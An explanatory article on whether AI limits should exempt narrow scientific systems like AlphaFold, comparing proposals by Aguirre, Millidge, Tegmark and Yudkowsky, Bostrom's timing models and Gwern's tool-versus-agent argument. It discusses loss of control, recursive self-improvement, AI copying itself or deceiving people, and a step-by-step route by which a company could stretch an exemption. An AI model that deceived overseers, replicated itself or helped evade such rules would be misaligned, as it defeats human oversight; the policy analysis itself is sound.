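# Narrow scientific AI exemptions and how they can widen into general AI development

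## Narrow scientific AI and how the category widens

Narrow scientific AI means systems that are built for one scientific task or field and would have to be rebuilt to do unrelated tasks. The usual example is programs that predict the shapes of proteins. General-purpose AI, such as the chatbots now in everyday use, means models that perform a wide range of tasks competently, including tasks their makers never trained them for. Many proposals to limit advanced AI would restrict general models but exempt narrow scientific ones, so that medical and materials research can continue while riskier work slows or stops.

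Anyone writing an exemption for narrow scientific AI has to define "narrow" or "scientific", and a lot of money depends on the definition. In *Keep the Future Human*, for example, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes capping the computation used to train and run AI. He would also hold developers strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and give the makers of more limited systems a safe harbour from that liability. Someone would then have to decide which systems count as limited, and companies would have a strong financial interest in the outcome, since Aguirre puts yearly investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Exempting scientific AI rather than narrow AI adds another problem, because general-purpose models also do science.

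### One narrow system and one general one

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it computationally. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes three inputs: the protein's amino-acid sequence, written as a string of letters; the sequences of related proteins, aligned with it; and, when available, the atomic coordinates of a few similar proteins whose structures are known. AlphaFold outputs a position in space for every atom heavier than hydrogen and a score for each amino acid that estimates how reliable the prediction is.

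In between, the network keeps two tables, one for the lined-up sequences and one for every pair of amino acids in the chain, and passes information between them through 48 successive blocks. The related sequences help because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. Another stage turns the table of pairs into atom positions, and the network runs its output through the same steps several times to refine it. During training, the developers compared predicted positions with experimentally measured ones and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. At CASP14, a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024, and the public database of AlphaFold's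 predictions holds over 214 million structures, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

AlphaFold cannot draft an email because it takes amino acid sequences as input and outputs only coordinates and confidence scores. To make it write English, engineers would have to replace its inputs, outputs, training data and measure of success, which would make it a different system.

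GPT-6.2 Astra, by comparison, is a language model that OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists producing office documents, writing software and operating a computer among its uses, and Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* adds scientific research and drafting court briefs. Text makes this range possible. Claude Fable 5.2, a rival model that Anthropic released the same month, takes in text and images and produces text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That text can be an email, a legal brief, a proof or a computer program.

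The range of abilities comes from the way developers train these models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation. Developers hide words in a vast body of text and train the model to fill them in. To do this well on arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation that is also useful for many other tasks. Aguirre adds that the text records people doing many different kinds of work. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to generate text, developed abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. He therefore rejects the suggestion that a language model counts as narrow because it has only one training task.

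Adapting such a model to a speciality takes little work. Mint describes OpenAI's "Astra for Law" as GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and TecAdmin reports that organisations can get it by passing a life sciences verification programme. Someone who knew either product only by its professional name could easily mistake it for a narrow tool.

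Many systems fall between the two examples. GreaterWrong's *Narrow AI* treats narrowness as a matter of degree, and Wang and colleagues find no consensus even on what to call the two kinds. Aguirre's examples show how hard it is to classify systems. He counts MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, as general-purpose AI, while the website of his essay, Keep The Future Human, gives DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo as an example of capable but narrow AI. But Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI that needs retraining for new tasks, and DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game, so MuZero seems narrow by his definition.

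The training method also does not show whether a system is narrow or general-purpose. Wang and colleagues regard self-supervision, the fill-in-the-blank training just described, as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. But Jumper and colleagues also hid parts of the protein sequences during training and had AlphaFold fill them in, a technique they took from the language model BERT. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a note that developers build some self-supervised systems for specific tasks.

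Some authors use "tool AI" only for narrow systems. Aguirre uses it for AI that stays under human control and does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, including general-purpose models of moderate ability. An exemption for tools in Aguirre's sense would therefore cover much more than protein predictors.

### How developers make models more capable

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In early 2025, Aguirre gave a figure of about 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP for the leading general models (1e25 is 10 to the power of 25). Jumper and colleagues trained an AlphaFold model on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, then fine-tuned it for four more days. Even at the chips' rated peak speed, that would be under 1e22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Aguirre's lower figure.

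Post-training is further training of an already trained model, using worked examples or reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues point out that the people who do it need not know how the original developers built the model. A chemistry firm could therefore adapt someone else's language model to its own field, and Wang and colleagues would still consider the result general-purpose AI.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers or actions, and training makes those that score well more likely. The method suits tasks that software can score with little computing power, such as winning a game or solving a mathematics problem whose answer can be checked.

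Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first externally released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes this as the capacity to contribute to improving AI systems, which is well short of a loop that runs without people. Still, AI research is itself a science, so an unqualified exemption for "scientific research" would cover it.

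### Four routes

Definitional drift is the gradual widening, in practice, of what people count as narrow scientific AI. The phrase is a description, not an established term, and others have discussed parts of the subject under different names. Wang and colleagues ask whether general-purpose AI makes a good "regulatory target", Aguirre writes about unexpected and emergent capabilities, and machine-learning researchers study transfer, which is improvement on tasks outside the training domain. The division into four routes below is this reference's own.

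1. A model gains wider abilities, or turns out to have had them already. Soon after AlphaFold's release, researchers found that simple changes to its input made it predict how proteins bind to one another.
2. Developers reuse in general models a method that somebody first worked out for a narrow domain. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, did this with a reinforcement-learning technique from its work on mathematics.
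3. A programme funded as science pays for general models. A ministry might vote money for AI in materials research, and the laboratory that receives it might train a large language model that also writes software.
4. Officials or courts read the words of an exemption more widely than its drafters meant. A clause on "AI for scientific discovery", written with protein predictors in mind, might come to shelter any chatbot that chemists use.

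An inspector would have to look for each of these in a different place. Testing a model can reveal wider abilities, but not whether its methods have been reused elsewhere. A technique from AlphaFold's published description could improve a chatbot while AlphaFold itself stayed just as narrow. Where science money pays for general models, the evidence is in budgets and contracts. Officials could also widen the exemption by reading a clause differently, which requires no technical change.

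AlphaFold's history is a mild case of widening. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended it from proteins to complexes that include DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions, nearly every molecular type in the public archive of solved structures. This large increase in scope mostly took deliberate redesign. The team replaced the component that processed related sequences with a simpler one, and replaced the stage that produced the structure with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The system still outputs only molecular structures. In these two papers, methods also mostly moved into scientific AI from elsewhere, whereas critics of exemptions worry about methods moving from scientific AI into general AI. AlphaFold took BERT's training objective from language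 processing, and Abramson and colleagues call their diffusion approach relatively standard. But two papers about one family of systems cannot show how often methods move in the direction that worries critics, and biologists had little reason to record it if they did.

Some bills already confuse generative AI with task-specific models. Wang and colleagues cite New York's A6453-B, which defines AI by its predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on stolen model weights clearly concern generative models. They also cite New Mexico's HB 60, whose definition includes systems that generate content, although its disclosure duties assume an identifiable dataset with identifiable factors, as a task-specific model would have. Neither example concerns a science exemption. Such confusion makes a badly fitting exemption more likely, but it isn't evidence that officials would stretch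 one over time.

### Drift and relabelling

A general model can end up under a science exemption through drift or deliberate relabelling. In drift, a team starts with a narrow system and extends it for scientific reasons. Each step is sensible, but at some point the label "narrow" stops being accurate, perhaps without anyone noticing. In relabelling, a developer who knows that a model is general calls it a science tool to escape a rule.

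*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists and cites a score on one science benchmark 9 percentage points above its predecessor's. OpenAI doesn't hide the model's general uses, since the same announcement advertises it for slides, spreadsheets and websites. A developer who made the claim about scientists in an application for an exemption and left out those other uses would be relabelling a general model as a scientific one.

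Drift and deliberate relabelling call for different defences. A regulator who re-examined exempt systems every year or so would probably catch much of the drift, since a team acting in good faith is not trying to hide anything. Even an honest team, though, may not look very hard for drift once the exemption is worth money. A developer who relabels deliberately will prepare for the examination, so the regulator would need records of training data, computation and customers, and some penalty for false records.

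Disputes about science exemptions are mainly about whether work on narrow scientific AI turns into general capability often enough, and in large enough steps, to matter, and whether any legal, technical or institutional test could detect and stop this. Someone who thinks it rarely happens can accept a loosely worded exemption. Someone who thinks it happens but that a test would catch it will want to concentrate on developing the test. Someone who expects it and trusts no test has to choose between giving up the exemption and accepting some general AI development under it.

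## The case for exempting narrow scientific AI from limits

Most people who argue for exempting scientific AI also want to slow or stop general AI. They think the danger comes from one kind of system, and that giving up protein predictors too would sacrifice a great deal without making anyone safer. But they define the dangerous kind differently, so their exemptions cover different systems.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

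Aguirre reads the letters of AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the danger comes from systems that rate high on all three. Writing in March 2025, he considered humans the only example of that combination. He argues that a machine with all three could replace people instead of helping them work.

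He worries less about systems that lack one of the three largely because they are more predictable. A top chess program plays moves that no person could foresee, but it does nothing except play chess. A general system can surprise even its developers, as GPT-4 did, and if it is also autonomous, it acts on its output without human involvement.

A system can therefore be very strong in one property if it is weak in another. Aguirre gives a rough test for each:

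- Autonomy is strong if the system performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily get it to.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new tasks.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at what it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

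AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, since all it does is predict protein structures. Aguirre would put no conditions on training such a system, and would base the checks required before release on its risks and uses.

A self-driving car is strong in autonomy and weak in generality. Aguirre doesn't say whether it counts as strong in intelligence, but a car that drove as well as an expert presumably would. Its developer would then have to register the system and get approval for a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. Aguirre adds that driving is less narrow than it looks. Relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world.

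A frontier agent such as GPT-6.2 Astra would probably count as strong in all three. Aguirre wrote 20 months before its release, but he already rated o3, a much earlier OpenAI model, as strong in intelligence. His autonomy test also covers what someone could easily get a system to do, so OpenAI couldn't avoid a strong autonomy rating just by selling the same model without the software that lets it act.

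Aguirre admits in a note that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing very hard on one tends to raise the others. He thinks it may be especially difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately weak at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. For scientific AI, the worry is that making a system more intelligent in one field also makes it more general. That didn't happen with AlphaFold, but better performance at driving seems to require broader knowledge.

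### Pausing only self-improvement

In September 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed restricting AI research, hardware design and AI-related coding because they contribute to recursive self-improvement. He thinks only this small part of AI work is deeply dangerous. He would also stop developers from training models on very long tasks that teach general strategic skills useful for taking over. Everything else could continue, including theorem provers, successors to AlphaFold and coding assistants that build ordinary business software. He regards basically all scientific discovery as completely safe.

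Millidge doubts that AI has anything like the general intelligence factor found in humans. He thinks models are very good at some things and poor at others mainly because of the datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring them) that developers choose to build. These take money and labour, so a company that spends money on practice tasks in AI research has less to spend on them in biology. On this view, a pause on AI research would free that money for biology, materials science and other fields.

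He therefore expects a well-designed pause to speed up science in the short run. Without one, he thinks, companies racing towards AI self-improvement would outbid everyone else for computing power and leave very little for scientists. Eventually the pause would slow science, because models would be less capable than self-improvement would have made them.

Millidge thinks that devoting the entire compute and data budget of a current frontier model to biology would likely improve the model's biological abilities by a factor of 10 to 100. He gives no data for this and doesn't say what a tenfold improvement would consist of. The figure may make more sense as an estimate of the increase in resources. If biology now gets between 1% and 10% of a frontier budget, giving it the whole budget would multiply its share by 10 to 100. Specialising would plausibly help, but the size of the gain is hard to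 estimate because ten times the resources may not produce ten times as many useful drugs, and there may not be enough good biological data to make use of them.

He thinks specialisation is worthwhile because transfer is weak, so a biology model would lose little by skipping other subjects. He also thinks weak transfer would keep that model safe, since it would be very unlikely to become good at AI research by itself.

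His last argument is about incentives. A complete ban would put AI companies out of business, giving them a strong reason to break it. Under Millidge's pause, they could still sell AI for every other purpose and remain enormously rich, which he thinks removes perhaps their strongest reason to break the rules. A company could still gain a lot by cheating, since the first to automate its own research might pull far ahead of the rest, but it would also risk losing a profitable business.

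### Exempting by control or by field

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would allow "tool AI". In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) defines this as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples include the Nobel Prize-winning work on AlphaFold, autonomous driving and today's military AI. He proposes that governments set safety standards, strict for dangerous tools and light for harmless ones, and allow any tool that meets them.

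This definition does not require a tool to be narrow. Tegmark excludes AGI because nobody knows how to control it, and he says companies could profit from it if they learned to. Until then, he wants the kind of numerical guarantee that regulators demand in other industries, with the developer supplying the evidence. He gives the example of jet engines, whose permitted failure rate he puts at below 0.0001% per hour.

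Critics replied that most people take "tool AI" to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up, whereas Tegmark's definition would include an independent agent as long as someone could control it. Another objection was that even a perfectly controllable assistant could help its user build an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted "superassistants" and allow more limited ones. That seems to bring back some limit on what even a controlled tool can do.

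Tegmark and Millidge also disagree about how far ability at AI research can be separated from other abilities. In the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* (2024), Tegmark argues that a machine able to outthink people in general would, by definition, also outdo them at AI research. Millidge is discussing specialist models, so the two claims don't directly contradict each other. They would conflict over a model in between, such as one that reads the literature of every science, plans experiments and writes the code to analyse them.

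Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, would allow the narrowest exemption. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He says he might make a single exception for AI that is trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the level where it starts talking or planning. He would drop even this exception if it complicated the ban at all.

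AlphaFold might never need the exception, because Yudkowsky's moratorium applies to large training runs and AlphaFold took very little compute to train. He would, however, lower the compute ceiling over time. The exception would matter for a future biology model on the scale of today's largest language models, the kind Millidge would like to see.

All four authors would let work like AlphaFold continue. Two other systems divide them more. (The entries apply each author's stated rule; only some of them are the author's own examples.)

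| | What earns an exemption | Self-driving car | Expert virology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Training only on biology, with no internet text, talking or planning | Not exempt, but possibly too small for the ban to reach | Exempt if it meets the training conditions |
| Tegmark | Evidence that people can control it | Allowed if it meets safety standards | Allowed only under strict standards |
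| Aguirre | Weakness in autonomy, generality or intelligence | Allowed, with more checks if it matches expert drivers | Probably more checks than other narrow systems |
| Millidge | Distance from AI research | Exempt | Exempt, with existing law handling misuse |

Biology is the only field Yudkowsky would consider exempting, but Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. They are worried about different dangers. Yudkowsky wants to prevent AI from escaping human control, which a model that can't talk or plan is unlikely to do. A person could still use such a model to design a virus. Millidge accepts this risk and compares it to the access web search already gives to dangerous knowledge. He expects existing laws and institutions to handle this risk better than they would handle self-improving AI.

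### A general model fine-tuned for chemistry

Suppose a company takes a general language model that can write essays and code, and fine-tunes it on chemical reactions and chemistry papers until it plans syntheses as well as a professional chemist. The company then applies for an exemption, though the model can still do most of what it did before.

Yudkowsky would turn it down on every count. Chemistry isn't biology, the model learned from internet text, and it talks and plans.

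Tegmark wouldn't care about the model's field or where the text came from, and he wouldn't treat the model more leniently because its purpose is scientific. He would want the company to show, with numbers, that people can keep it under control. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent would face stricter standards than one that plans holidays. Tegmark doesn't explain how a company would calculate a failure rate for a language model, so this application might stall.

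Under Aguirre's rules, the answer depends on the model the company started with. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality. Read literally, his test for intelligence requires a general model to match experts across a broad range of tasks. Raising GPT-4 to expert level in chemistry alone would not meet that test, so it would stay lightly regulated. If the company started with a model as capable as o3, the result would be strong in two properties. Adding software that let it run a laboratory by itself would make it strong in all three. The company couldn't call the model narrow in any of these cases, because Aguirre reserves that word for systems designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited scope.

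Aguirre expects developers to build models that combine general ability with a speciality. He thinks developers with limited compute might use half of it for general training and half for a narrower set of tasks. The resulting model would be superhuman in its speciality and have near-human general ability. Aguirre presents such systems as a way to get more out of AI without building AGI, so "narrow AI" in his essay covers more than systems like AlphaFold.

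Millidge would probably approve the fine-tuning, since he lists applied chemistry among the fields that a pause should leave alone. He would have more trouble with the underlying model. If its developers had trained it on AI research tasks after the pause began, they would have broken the rules before the chemists fine-tuned it. If they had done so earlier, the chemistry company would be improving a model that could already do AI research, and Millidge doesn't say what should happen to such models.

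### The cost of waiting

One objection is that an exemption preserves only some of the benefits of AI. If general AI would cure diseases that narrow tools can't, holding it back would lead to deaths it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much risk would be worth taking to prevent those deaths. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

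In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, then launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. This compares launching immediately with never launching at all. Aguirre and Tegmark want to wait until AGI is safe, so Bostrom's models of timing are a better test of their position. In these, safety research lowers the risk over time while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

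Aguirre replies that we may lose "surprisingly little" by sticking to tools. Narrow systems are already superhuman at many scientific tasks, and plenty of biologists and chemists could use them. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But a society that waits can still build AGI later, and he thinks almost everyone would still live to benefit, whereas a mistake made in a hurry could be permanent. Tegmark says AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

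Aguirre's "almost everyone" is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's death toll. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so more than 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year wait. Launching AGI early might not save them, and it might kill everyone else as well. But Aguirre's claim is much more plausible if narrow tools bring most of the medical progress in the meantime.

Bostrom partly agrees. He says that a medical breakthrough, especially against ageing, could justify a much longer delay to AGI, and that it could come from specialised AI or from systems that fall short of AGI. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI. Most people could expect to live that long, and no more of them would die during the wait than would die during a wait of less than ten years today.

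Bostrom doubts that such a breakthrough will come quickly, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Even if deaths did fall that far, the best pause in his model would not become dramatically longer with future years of life discounted at 3% a year. At 1.5%, it lengthens more, especially if AGI starts out very risky. Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations, but he notes that counting them can, in theory, justify very long delays if the delays make extinction less likely.

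Millidge's answer is more optimistic than Aguirre's or Tegmark's. If money and computing power moved from AI research to biology, patients would get new treatments sooner during the first years of a pause, and there would be no sacrifice to defend until later. But companies would have to choose to spend the money that way, and his proposal would equally allow them to spend it on advertising or entertainment.

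### What the case depends on

These arguments all depend on specialised systems being able to do a large share of the science people want from AI. AlphaFold is good evidence that they can when the task is well defined and has a large archive of solved examples to learn from. It is weaker evidence for work such as deciding which cause of a disease to investigate. Aguirre would leave that work to scientists, which is reasonable but slower if general models turn out to be good at it.

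The authors also rely on different assumptions. Millidge's argument requires transfer to be weak, so that a model trained intensively on biology or mathematics doesn't also become a good AI researcher. Aguirre's requires that developers can raise one of his three properties a long way without raising the other two, which he admits is difficult. Tegmark's allows for strong transfer but requires a way to guarantee that people can control a capable model. Aguirre, who also wants such guarantees, says that formal proofs currently work for quite short programs and simple properties. Yudkowsky assumes the least because he would rule out text, conversation and planning, but his exception would also exclude most of the AI that scientists use.

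An exemption also works only if someone can tell permitted work from forbidden work. Millidge concedes that his version would be much harder to enforce than a simple limit on large concentrations of computing power.

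## The case against relying on the exemption

Critics of the exemption make two objections. Some agree that a protein predictor is safe, but expect companies to stretch the exemption until it covers models that aren't. Others think "narrow scientific AI" is the wrong category to write into law, even if nobody abuses the exemption.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

The best-known argument about incentives is that they favor autonomous AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern distinguishes tool AIs, which only answer questions, from agent AIs, which act on their answers. A tool AI might score chemical structures by how likely they are to make useful drugs, and doctors would decide which ones to test in patients. Gwern expects agents to beat tools because agents are faster and learn better.

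The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law. If human checking takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, faster software can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, human oversight causes half the delay in a trading program, so the firm can at most double its speed unless it removes the person. Something similar happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games.

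Amdahl's law implies that removing people from laboratory science saves little time when the experiments themselves are slow. If an experiment takes three weeks and a chemist takes an hour to approve it, removing the chemist saves only an hour. The pressure to remove people should be stronger in work that happens entirely on computers, such as searching gene databases or proving theorems.

Gwern argues that agents also learn better because they can choose what to look at next. In one simple problem, the number of examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of *ε* is roughly proportional to 1/*ε* if the examples are random, and to log(1/*ε*) if the learner picks them. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 1,000 examples versus 10. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

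According to this argument, a company that keeps its chemistry model a pure tool will lose business to a rival whose model runs searches and picks experiments. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about today's AI labs, arguing that they build agents because their users want them.

None of this shows that narrow systems become general, since AlphaGo became more autonomous and still only played Go. But an agent doing research needs many skills that aren't specific to its field, such as reading papers, writing software and deciding what to do when something fails. When Anthropic set AI agents to look for new enzymes in September 2026, for example, the agents wrote their own programs to explore the databases, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make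 a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern cites, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Another reply is that most of the intelligence in current systems comes from predicting a fixed body of data, and that agency is a thin layer on top. That may be true, but it doesn't help a regulator much if a company can add that layer after receiving its exemption. Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. The pressure to adopt them will remain, though, so somebody would have to keep defending the exemption's limits.

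### What money does to a definition

Hardly anyone disputes that AlphaFold is narrow, partly because nobody gains by disputing it. People also share rough intuitions about which systems come close enough to AGI to need checking. Those intuitions may be good enough for informal discussion, but they won't settle disputes when billions of dollars depend on how a regulator classifies a model.

Ordinary law can tolerate many vague terms. If a court wrongly calls a murder manslaughter, the error is terrible for the people involved, but society survives it. The threat of prison also keeps most people from coming close to breaking the law. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, posted in September 2025 by a lawyer turned AI safety researcher, argues that a ban on AGI would have neither protection, because a single error could be catastrophic and the penalties would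 probably be fines, which companies can treat as a cost of doing business.

The lawyer compares this to tax avoidance. Multinationals go as far as the law allows and, on the lawyer's rough guess, get away with perhaps 80% of what it was meant to prevent. In-house lawyers at AI companies would look for the grey areas in a ban in the same way.

The proposed remedy is to define the prohibited precursors in advance. A ban on "AI that could cause human extinction" can't work, because conclusive proof that a system was covered would come too late. Nuclear agreements instead use measurable quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km. For AI, the lawyer suggests listing abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people systematically, though only as illustrations. A developer whose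 system crossed a threshold would be liable before any harm occurred, whatever the developer intended.

The post is about bans, but its argument also applies to exemptions, since "narrow scientific AI" is about as vague as "AGI". It also suggests an alternative to a science exemption, which is to ban AI that can copy itself or deceive people. AlphaFold can do neither, so the ban wouldn't cover it, but it would cover an AI scientist that could do both, however good its science.

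Precise lists can fail as well. One reader of the post cited the US ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features but left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Wang and colleagues describe a case from science, the European law on genetically modified crops. It covers crops that breeders alter with recombinant DNA, a technique for inserting or changing specific genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and got commercially useful crops that the law didn't cover. These crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

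The lawyer would presumably answer that the European law should have named a dangerous property instead of a method. A list of abilities should be harder to get around than a list of methods, if someone can test for the abilities reliably.

### How an exempt model could learn AI research

Millidge, who would exempt nearly all science but forbid work on recursive self-improvement, describes how his own line might fail. Someone argues that practice tasks in machine-learning research also help with biology, the tasks go into the training of an exempt model, and that model turns out to be able to improve AI. He covers this in a sentence, but it involves several separate steps:

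1. The rules forbid training a model on AI research and allow any amount of training on biology.
2. A company with a biology model asks to add practice tasks from machine-learning research. It says that designing experiments, fixing code and interpreting noisy results will make the model a better biologist.
3. The regulator can't easily disprove this. A proper test would mean training the model twice, with and without the disputed tasks, and comparing the results.
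4. The regulator accepts the tasks as part of a biology programme.
5. The company trains the model, which gets better at what it practises, including AI research.
6. The company, or somebody else with access to the model, uses it to improve AI systems. The model still has its exemption.

This can happen without anyone lying. The company may sincerely believe what it says in step 2, and it may be right. AlphaFold's developers did machine-learning research to predict protein structures. A model trained to build a better AlphaFold would be learning both biology and AI research.

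The exemption can fail even if Millidge is right in thinking that transfer is weak. In that case, machine-learning tasks do little for biology, and the regulator should turn the company down. But if the regulator approves them, the model practises AI research directly and can become good at it without transfer. If transfer is strong, the company has a better case, but Millidge loses his reason for thinking that a biology model would stay safe.

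Supporters of an exemption could break the chain at step 4 by excluding all machine-learning tasks, even those that would help with biology. Some biology models would be worse as a result, but that seems a minor loss if self-improvement is as dangerous as Millidge believes. The regulator would still have to rule on tasks that belong to both fields, such as building a protein predictor. Millidge says enforcement would require continuously monitoring exactly which datasets and practice tasks go into large training runs.

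Aguirre's and Tegmark's proposals partly answer step 3, because both would require developers to show that their more capable systems are safe. If the regulator couldn't tell whether a model was safe, that would count against the company. The company would still have an incentive to produce a flattering case, but it would have to convince a regulator that could refuse.

Defenders of the exemption could also point out that even a ban without exemptions has to define AGI or a large training run, and that companies would fight over those definitions too. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace the exemption with a vaguer rule. It is weaker against a plain cap on training compute, where companies would mostly argue about a number.

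### Regulating uses instead of models

Wang and colleagues recommend leaving the distinction between narrow and general models out of most rules and regulating how people use AI and what happens as a result. One general model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce software. The corresponding worries are discrimination, unsuitable content, breaches of confidentiality and security holes, and no single rule about the model addresses them all. These uses share only technical properties, such as the model's size and training compute. Rules based on those properties are easy to apply, but a compute threshold can cover a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little compute to train.

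Under rules of this kind, a science exemption would serve little purpose, and officials would not have to decide whether a model was narrow. In the earlier example of a language model fine-tuned for chemistry, drug-safety rules would apply when someone used the model to develop a medicine, and employment law would apply when someone used it to choose between job applicants.

The same approach can deal with a dangerous narrow model, such as an expert virology system. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing all the steps that lead to harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon starts with an idea, turns it into biological data such as a pathogen's genome, makes a live organism from the data, and then has to grow, test and spread it. AI can shorten the early steps, for example by reviewing the literature and designing experiments. The later steps still require materials and a laboratory,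 so governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and enforce laboratory security. These measures apply equally whether someone uses an exempt virology model or a chatbot.

Supporters of limits on general AI would reply that this leaves out their main worry. If a company automates its own AI research and loses control of the result, there may be no customer or application to regulate. A law could treat AI research as a use and restrict it, which is part of what Millidge proposes. But a rule that applies only after consequences appear has the same fault the lawyer found in bans defined by outcome.

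Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They allow technical limits as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules about uses and effects are impractical for the risk in question.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of a technical rule outweigh the damage it does.

They count loss of control over advanced AI among the catastrophic risks that may justify such a rule, and compare it to nuclear safety, where governments restrict materials instead of waiting for accidents. They also say that there is little or no historical data on catastrophic harms, so people will disagree about whether a harm is plausible enough to justify the rule.

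The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. For ordinary harms such as discrimination, rules on how AI is used could replace a science exemption. But a government that also capped training compute to prevent a catastrophe would still have to decide whether to exempt the climate model.

### General models as scientific tools

The category would also be wrong if general models did most science better than narrow ones. Scientists would then have good reason to ask for an exemption that includes general models.

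Much of the recent evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". The Free Press Journal (*OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*) reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems after performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems. Leech et al. very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

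Mathematicians are still checking these claims. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

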